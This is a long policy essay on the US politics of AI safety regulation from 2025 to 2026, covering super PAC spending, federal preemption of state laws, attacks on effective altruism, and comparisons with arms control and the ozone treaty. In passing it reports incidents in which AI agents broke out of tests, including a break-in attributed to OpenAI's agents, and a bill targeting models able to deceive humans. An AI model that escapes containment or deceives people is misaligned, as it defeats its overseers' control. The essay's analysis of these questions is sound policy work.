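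These views conflict less than they seem to. If Kingdon is right, a surge of political will mostly leads lawmakers to pass something, and what they pass depends on the drafts available. Careful drafting therefore becomes more valuable as political will grows. 80,000 Hours reaches much the same conclusion and urges people to write good legislation before the next shock. It expects that when the shock comes, the typical lawmaker in the debate will know less about AI than now and the public will be angrier. In November, members of Congress from both parties, led by Moran and others, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

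80,000 Hours expects the slogan after the next disaster to be "ban superintelligence", but the current draft of such a ban isn't ready. Steinhauser praised the bill's sponsors but wouldn't endorse it, and called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans. Some models on the market arguably have that ability already, so a regulator enforcing the text literally might have to withdraw products that millions of people use. If the sponsors don't intend that, they need to specify how much deception counts, who tests for it and what happens to models already on sale.

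## Why did organised opposition form, and what has it changed?

Companies and their investors have good reason to fight a law that might force the companies to withdraw popular products. Some investors began organising well before anyone in Congress proposed banning superintelligence. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on election campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. The Trump administration opposes many of the same laws. Critics on the left also object to the AI safety worldview, but they want more regulation of AI, mostly to address harms it already causes.

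### The case against the programme

Opponents in the administration and the industry consider the danger speculative. In September 2026 Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over", as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. More careful critics accept that AI can do harm, but want governments to regulate particular uses and wait for evidence, because rules for an imagined machine may not suit the one companies eventually build. The break-ins of summer 2026 showed that agents can escape a test, but did not show that they could wipe out humanity.

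Opponents also worry about open models, whose developers publish the weights and which many small firms and academics build on. A developer can't shut down copies that other people hold, so a legal duty to do so could make publishing too risky. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford raised this objection to SB 1047 in 2024, before she helped lead Governor Newsom's expert group. Legislators limited the duty to copies the developer still controlled, and later state laws put their heaviest duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Those changes answer much of the complaint, though a small firm could still struggle if every state wrote different rules. Leading the Future therefore wants a single national framework. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, promised to protect consumers without handing the technology to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super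 PAC* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The administration warns that slowing American developers would let China overtake them. This is a strong objection to a halt that binds only American companies, and people who want careful developers to stay ahead make much the same argument. The objection is weak when applied to incident reports, because having to tell a state office that a model escaped would hardly slow a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one.

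Many opponents also distrust the people behind the proposals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, calls groups linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that he had earlier accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A few donors do pay for much of the research, many of the congressional fellows and some of the campaigning. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that an audit requirement is a bad idea.

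### Critics who want more regulation

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, shares almost nothing with Leading the Future except a dislike of the AI safety worldview. In the group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists reason about them. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people outweighs any present injustice. Yet the 1 per cent comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, not from observed frequencies like those of coin tosses. Müller and Spielkamp also complain that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align it but forget to ask whether anyone should build it.

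The objection to the arithmetic works against strict longtermists, but the case for AI safety doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. The 1 per cent is still a guess, so the complaint about false precision still applies, but a government that ignored the risk would also be relying on a guess about its size.

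Müller and Spielkamp want assessments of how AI affects people's rights, investigations into discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI, and a say for the communities affected. They could probably support outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also claim that longtermism suits the current US administration. That claim became hard to believe once the administration made effective altruists its enemy.

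### What the opponents stopped

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators softened this moratorium and tied it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Child-safety groups opposed it because they wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots, unions because they wanted limits on automated management, and Senator Marsha Blackburn because she wanted to protect a Tennessee law against imitating musicians' voices. AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium, but given the margin, it would probably have failed without them.

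Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered burdensome, and states that had them could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules. A president can't cancel a state law by order, because that takes a court or Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026.

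The administration had more success in Utah, where it was dealing with fellow Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had proposed HB 286. Like California's SB 53, the bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate.

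The letter probably helped defeat HB 286, since it came from the president's staff and went to the Republican who led the chamber where the bill died. But the bill might have failed anyway, because Utah's regular session lasts only 45 days and many bills run out of time. Defying the White House evidently didn't end Fiefia's career. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

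The opponents have also affected what Congress will consider. Technology companies have asked for preemption of state laws for years, and the main House proposals of 2026 offered it in exchange for federal safety duties. Safety advocates who want a national law must therefore decide which state laws they would give up for it, and their allies have strong opinions about that choice.

### What allies ask for in return

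Prominent AI safety groups rejected the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, even though it would have put much of the states' frontier AI laws into federal law. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Representative Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors. The advertisements did not mention the draft's safety measures. They linked preemption of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

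Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the safety groups deliberately chose to wait, expecting a better deal, and to commit to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Child-safety groups, unions and populists in that alliance would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models alone. He considers both choices defensible but fears that the movement's champions will end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He also worries that a politician who cares about AI safety and is willing to compromise may keep quiet after watching what happened to Trahan.

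The allies have good reasons of their own, because states have passed many of the rules that protect the people these allies represent. California requires companies to have a procedure for chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts, and Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. If Congress overrode laws like these and offered only frontier safety rules in return, a parent or a job applicant would lose protection without any benefit they would notice.

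The draft was meant to override only laws about developing AI models. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned in June that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against other measures, according to Broadband Breakfast. The worry is realistic because a company's lawyers could argue that a rule about how a chatbot talks to children is really a rule about how the company trains it.

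By November, Trahan was rewriting her later bill to override only weaker state laws, which is much closer to what the alliance wanted. The Democrats' election victory may have done more to cause this change than the advertisements did. Still, the alliance has changed what some safety groups campaign for. It began by opposing one bad bill and now helps decide which safety bills its members can support.

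### Who spent what in 2026

Preemption also divides the groups that spend money on elections. Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The nonprofit eventually raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic bars the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on federal elections, but the group can still use that money for research and polling, and spend other donors' money on candidates.

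Most of the figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's post-election report, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national framework with light rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz | Anthropic and AI safety supporters |
| Money raised | Claimed $140m; had reported over $75m by April 2026 | $80m, for its nonprofit arm |
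| Spent on the midterms | At least $54m | Over $63m, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Official filings show lower sums. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed them and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share of the primary spending at $27.4 million. The group had spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). These total about $35 million, well short of the $54 million in the table. Late spending and state races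 probably explain some of the difference.

Both networks also hide some of their donors or spending. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Public First's main demand is that AI companies disclose more, but its nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs when Transformer examined its records for *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

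The win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First's rate looks worse partly because it supported several Republicans in a year when Democrats did very well.

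Leading the Future's clearest success came in June, when Bores lost his primary although Public First had spent almost twice as much backing him as the group had spent opposing him. OpenAI employees protested, however, and Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million, having told staff the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC then spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

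Candidates don't always side with the groups that fund their campaigns. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. But opponents of a federal law need fewer senators on their side than its supporters do because, as Hunt pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

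### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration began attacking the movement's reputation as well as its proposals. Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September. Within days a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the effective altruism label earlier in the year, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. According to *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones, 2026), Trump wrote that people who warned about AI would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's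 interests at heart.

A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Its author claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", that the movement put "shrimp over families", and that Amodei had helped build its network. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls the document "a White House memo". But Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House. The memo is therefore better evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to think than of official policy.

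Amodei has some real connections to effective altruism. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. But neither sibling identifies as an effective altruist, and the memo did not tie Amodei directly to most of the beliefs it attacked. Effective altruists are easy to caricature. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of them leaned left and three-quarters were white. Some fund work on shrimp welfare, but that has no bearing on whether a model can escape its developer's control.

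Anthropic had been distancing itself from effective altruism since before the campaign, while the movement's own organisations chose to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that the attention gave the movement a chance to do better. He added that effective altruists have for years given much more to global health and development than to AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

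So far the campaign seems to have had little effect on policy. Public worry about AI grew while it was under way, and five days after Curi and Caputo described the memo, Trump signed his safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies. The campaign could be having larger effects that outsiders don't see. For example, a Republican senator may now hesitate to hire a fellow whose programme has taken money from effective altruists.

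### Did somebody plan the alarm?

Writers at The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, make a more serious accusation. They claim to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face break-in, the statement "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown.

They document many ties. The nonprofits Guidelight and Encode helped organise the statement. A leader of Guidelight used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Encode has taken money from the Future of Life Institute. Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in with METR, has taken money from Coefficient Giving. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old and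 had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel reposted the announcement within 15 minutes.

The interview shows that Coxon planned his announcement with a newspaper, and the quick reposts suggest that some people knew it was coming. People who resign in protest often arrange publicity. The writers infer a plan covering the whole summer from the order of events and from who knows whom. Some of that evidence is thin, such as who once dated whom and who has an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can open.

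A few donors fund a large share of AI safety work, so many of the people who responded to the break-in would have shared a funder whether or not they had planned their response. Messages or instructions could show that there was a plan, rather than just a small field, but the article contains none. The article also includes the FRONTIER Act in the sequence, although a prominent safety group had attacked one of the Act's sponsors over her earlier draft that same summer. OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible for the break-in, even though it had strong reasons to play the incident down.

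Both sides make similar accusations. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* repeats its claim that effective altruists in San Francisco created Humans First, a group that protests against data centres, and made conservatives its public face. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link anonymous accounts that mock "doomers" to the super PAC Leading the Future, and note that one account appeared ten days after the super PAC's nonprofit filed its founding papers. That timing justifies a closer look, but it proves no more here than timing does in the case against Coxon.

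### Did the movement provoke its opponents?

Some people sympathetic to AI safety think the movement is to blame for much of the opposition to it. Transformer recounts that when researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, the main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley considers effective altruists nearly as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". If the movement had explained itself to more people, it might have had more defenders when Sacks and Hegseth attacked it.

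The rival explanation is that any costly regulation would have met the same resistance, and several facts support it. The cryptocurrency industry built Fairshake to fight rules that had nothing to do with AI catastrophe. The state law Trump named in Executive Order 14365 was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms and is much closer to what AlgorithmWatch wants than to what AI safety advocates want. Leading the Future started a few months before Public First, so Public First's campaign money can't have provoked investors into creating it. Leading the Future's ads to voters are mostly about subjects such as jobs and immigration, which would be odd if dislike of effective altruism were its main motive.

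The cost of the movement's proposals to companies therefore explains the investors' opposition, and most of the opposition's funding, better than the movement's methods do. The methods better explain the form the attacks took, because closed networks and undisclosed donors gave opponents something to expose. They also help explain the opposition from critics on the left, who have no investments to protect and would object to a small group of wealthy donors setting priorities even if the proposals cost companies nothing.

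Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and to find only a handful of safety organisations ready to take their donations. He warns that concentrating the money in those few groups could galvanise opponents and damage the whole cause. Spreading it more widely would give opponents a less convenient target, but investors would still have the same financial reasons to resist regulation.

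## What became of earlier expert campaigns against technological dangers?

Some earlier expert campaigns against dangerous technologies are old enough to judge by their results. In 1963 scientists who feared radioactive fallout helped end American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the open air. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty based on an idea that a small community of strategists had promoted for 15 years. In 1987 atmospheric chemists and sympathetic officials won limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Each campaign got a treaty, but some of the treaties removed far more danger than others.

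### The strategists who opposed defence

In the 1950s some American strategists and scientists came to believe that the United States would be safer if it left its cities open to Soviet missiles. They reasoned that neither side gains by attacking first if each knows the other could still destroy its cities in return. A missile defence weakens this deterrent. A defence that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a surprise attack, so its owner may be tempted to attack in a crisis, and the other side may be tempted to attack even sooner. In calmer times the other side can respond by building more missiles. The strategists therefore wanted both countries to protect their weapons and leave their people exposed.

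Adler (1992) argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* that an American epistemic community, a network of experts who shared beliefs and a policy programme, brought this reasoning into government and then to Moscow. At RAND, which then worked mainly for the air force, the logician Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, used game theory to show that enemies can have a common interest in restraint. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, directed the staff of a secret 1957 review of civil defence, which convinced him that no amount of defence could protect the American public in a global nuclear war.

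Adler describes the nuclear arms control community as several factions that disagreed about a good deal but had common ground against rivals such as the strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. Some of the community's scientists wanted disarmament and backed arms control only as a temporary measure. The AI safety movement's split over halting development may therefore do less harm than Cross's condition of unity suggests, as long as the factions can agree on the next step.

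The strategists reached power through advisory posts. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of science advisers that included Wiesner into the White House. Wiesner later became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Kennedy's defence secretary filled senior Pentagon jobs with RAND analysts. According to Adler, most senior officers still found the theory odd because it seemed to imply that American forces should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

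Soviet scientists heard the argument against missile defences at the Pugwash conferences, informal East–West meetings that began in 1957, and in a smaller Soviet-American study group in the 1960s. Their government took longer to accept it. In June 1967 the American defence secretary told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and Kosygin answered angrily that defending one's own people was moral. By the end of 1970, however, Soviet negotiators were offering a treaty that would limit defences alone.

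Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The United States opened its site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. It also built a large radar in Siberia, which it admitted in 1989 had broken the treaty. Still, neither country built a nationwide missile defence while the treaty lasted.

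Both governments had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, and Americans around Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the American system. Moscow may have feared that the Americans would build a better one. But two governments that find a weapon too expensive can each stop building it without promising to stay defenceless. That promise makes sense mainly to people who think even their own defences are dangerous, and Adler explains where that belief came from.

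The strategists had much less success with offensive weapons. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. The United States had just begun deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The number of American warheads that could reach the Soviet Union roughly doubled during the decade. The total American stockpile, including shorter-range weapons, fell from about 26,000 in 1970 to about 23,000 in 1986. Over the same period, the Soviet stockpile grew, by outside estimates, from under 12,000 to around 40,000.

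By the strategists' own reasoning, the new missiles made the world less safe. One missile with ten warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and it is also a tempting target, so whoever fires first gains. American planners wanted multiple warheads largely to overwhelm a Soviet defence, but they kept deploying them after the treaty ruled that defence out. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser throughout, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

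No nuclear war followed, though nobody can tell how much the treaty contributed to that. The big reductions, from about 70,000 warheads worldwide to about 12,000 today, came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives some credit to Soviet scientists with old Western contacts, who advised Gorbachev against matching Ronald Reagan's planned space-based defence. If he is right, some of the benefit of those early conversations took 20 years to appear.

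The idea that missile defence is dangerous never convinced everyone in Washington. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, mainly to build defences against countries such as North Korea, and it left in June 2002. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Negotiating Stability*, Bush tried to reassure Russia by offering to cut deployed warheads. The resulting Moscow Treaty set a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 but provided no way to check it. The withdrawal also contributed to Russia's development of hypersonic missiles meant to get past American defences, much as the strategists of the 1960s would have predicted.

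Other agreements have also lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and describes the years since as a "Great Expiry". It finds that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight.

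### Fallout and the test ban

Many of the same scientists had earlier worked for a ban on nuclear tests. Some worried mostly about fallout, which reached people through milk and other food, while others thought a ban would slow the development of new weapons. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected. Its fallout contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

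Public fear put nuclear testing on the agenda, but the scientists who advised Eisenhower and Kennedy mostly argued about detection. In summer 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of listening posts could monitor a ban. An observer quoted by Adler recalled that the Western scientists often expected to convince their Eastern colleagues by logical argument. Then American physicists pointed out that a bomb set off inside a huge underground cavity would shake the ground much less. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that this effect was real but that its practical importance depended on guesses about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the guesses that made cheating look easiest.

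The historian Paul Rubinson argues that these scientists gained influence only by accepting the nuclear deterrent, although many had first opposed testing out of moral concern. Their reliance on technical expertise then worked against them. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, tied nuclear weapons to national security, and other equally qualified physicists told Congress that a ban was unworkable or not worth having. Legislators could choose the experts they preferred, and the scientists who favoured a ban lost some of their reputation for objectivity.

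By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The negotiators couldn't close this gap or settle the inspection procedures, so the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

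Testing moved underground and sped up. By the usual counts, the United States carried out about 330 tests before the treaty was signed and about 700 afterwards, while the Soviet Union carried out about 220 before and nearly 500 after. Kennedy had promised his generals a vigorous underground programme to get their support. France and China didn't join, and they kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

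The health danger fell. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and has since dropped by well over 90%. Much of that drop is probably due to the treaty, because the three countries that signed it had carried out nearly all the open-air tests until then. The treaty did little to limit new weapons, because underground tests were good enough to develop the warheads for the multiple-warhead missiles of the 1970s. It may even have made a complete ban harder to get, since the public lost much of its interest once there was no longer fallout in its milk. Governments finished negotiating a complete ban only in 1996. The United States has never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

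### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the very stable gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so each atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

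CFCs in spray cans were an easy target. Johnson Wax, a large American manufacturer, dropped them within about a year, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, refused to admit there was a problem. International talks stalled in the early 1980s while other uses of CFCs grew, and by 1984 world production was higher than it had been before the bans.

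Haas, in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), credited the eventual breakthrough largely to an epistemic community spread over several countries. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them work out their policies. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas had in mind, including Rowland, Molina, scientists at NASA, and Richard Benedick, the State Department official who became the chief American negotiator. Because Benedick led the American delegation, the community didn't need to lobby it from outside.

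In May 1985 Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

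Companies did switch, and countries have ended about 99 per cent of their production and use of the controlled chemicals, according to the UN Environment Programme. In the best-known case of cheating, scientists who sample the air at remote stations reported in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although production should have been close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 emissions were falling again.

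The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. According to the official scientific assessment in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009, NASA's Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and two-thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to reduce those as well.

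### Did the experts win it, or did DuPont?

Several scholars think Haas gave the experts too much credit. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because the limits would be profitable. In their account, DuPont earned little from CFCs, and a ban would force customers to buy expensive substitutes that DuPont was better placed than its rivals to make. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) makes a broader argument about technological power. It accepts that governments partly forced companies to innovate, but argues that the companies able to supply new technology had a central role of their own, because the solution depended mainly on that technology.

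DuPont's record makes the simple version of this argument hard to accept. The company stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when it seemed likely. So the threat of regulation, which existed because of the science, helps explain the substitutes. At the start of March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel had reported falling ozone over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It may have been waiting for a good moment, but the new evidence seems the more likely cause.

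Much of the threat came from American law. The Clean Air Act already allowed the government to regulate CFCs, and in 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued to force a decision on whether to do so. American manufacturers then had a good reason to want a treaty, because any domestic limits would not apply to their foreign competitors. Companies that ask Congress for one national AI law instead of many state laws are reasoning similarly.

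Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubted that scientists agreed as much in 1987 as Haas's account implies. She thinks the officials who interpreted the science for ministers had as much influence as the scientists. Nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone hole, and the negotiators officially left it out of their discussions, but Litfin thinks it affected them anyway by making the worst forecasts believable. In Congress in summer 2026, the break-ins similarly made old warnings about AI easier to believe without proving most of them.

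The treaty's design probably did the most to get countries to join and comply. Members couldn't trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), emphasises the expert panels that met after 1987, where engineers from the industries that used CFCs worked out how quickly each use could end. Ministers could then tighten the limits without guessing whether industry could meet them.

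Haas's experts still seem essential at the start, since CFCs have no smell, colour or immediate effect and nobody would have thought of limiting them without the chemistry. But the chemistry had been public for 13 years before the Montreal Protocol. In the mid-1980s, American producers came to expect regulation and had a new product in prospect, and the discovery of the ozone hole gave everybody a reason to hurry.

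### Why ozone was easier

| | Missile defence | Nuclear tests | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Good on how hard defence was, poor on strategy | Good on the existence of fallout, poor on detecting hidden tests | Incomplete in 1987, strong from 1988 | Poor on how likely a catastrophe is |
| Cost of compliance | Saved money | Low, since tests could continue underground | Moderate, and lower than industry had warned | Low for reporting, very high for stopping |
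| Producers | Two governments | Four governments in 1963, and China soon after | A few large chemical companies made most CFCs | A few leading developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| Verification | Satellites could see radars and launch sites | Easy in the open air, hard underground | Air samples and trade records | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Substitutes | More offensive missiles | Underground tests | Other chemicals and methods | No safer product that does the same job |

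The available substitutes explain how these campaigns turned out much better than the number of producers does, since that number was small every time. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, so a manufacturer could obey the treaty and keep its customers. Governments that gave up missile defences or open-air nuclear tests also found substitutes, but these kept the arms race going, so the governments changed their conduct without removing much of the danger.

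If a law restricts large training runs, an AI company may spend its money on making smaller models safer, or find a way to get the same dangerous abilities from less computing. The safety work that would make the first response attractive is still immature. Companies can't yet get a model that is both as capable as their rivals' and reliably under control. If they could, much of the argument about halting development would disappear.

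The ozone campaign also had the advantage that nobody wanted CFCs for their own sake. *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and that control must be feasible. On a similar test, CFCs would rate very low for value, and leaky missile defences not much higher. Advanced AI rates extremely high because governments expect it to strengthen their economies as well as their armies.

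### Where the likeness to AI fails

Maas (2019), in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear history. International norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised experts can get arms control started. The third, more discouraging lesson is that many military AI systems will have "normal accidents", which happen when the parts of a complicated system interact in ways nobody foresaw. Maas therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. Trump and Xi reportedly gave such an assurance in Shenzhen, promising to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

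Belfield cited the ABM strategists as a precedent for AI researchers, but reported that some scholars doubt whether experts on military AI form a coherent enough group to repeat their success. By 2020 these experts had got autonomous weapons onto the international agenda but had not won a ban. Schelling and Wiesner had to persuade officials, whereas AI researchers can also refuse to do the work. Belfield thought this gave them a second source of influence, because companies and universities compete for a limited number of skilled researchers. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

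McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out a drawback of the researchers' value to companies. Governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, and most of the scientists who worked on them were in government programmes. Private companies develop frontier AI, and its experts are closer to commercial interests. A senator in 1963 might have wondered whether a physicist was naive about the Russians, but would have had less reason to suspect a financial interest. Ozone is a better comparison here, since private companies also made CFCs. But most of the chemists who warned about CFCs didn't work for DuPont, while many of the people who know most about the dangers of frontier models work for the companies that train them.

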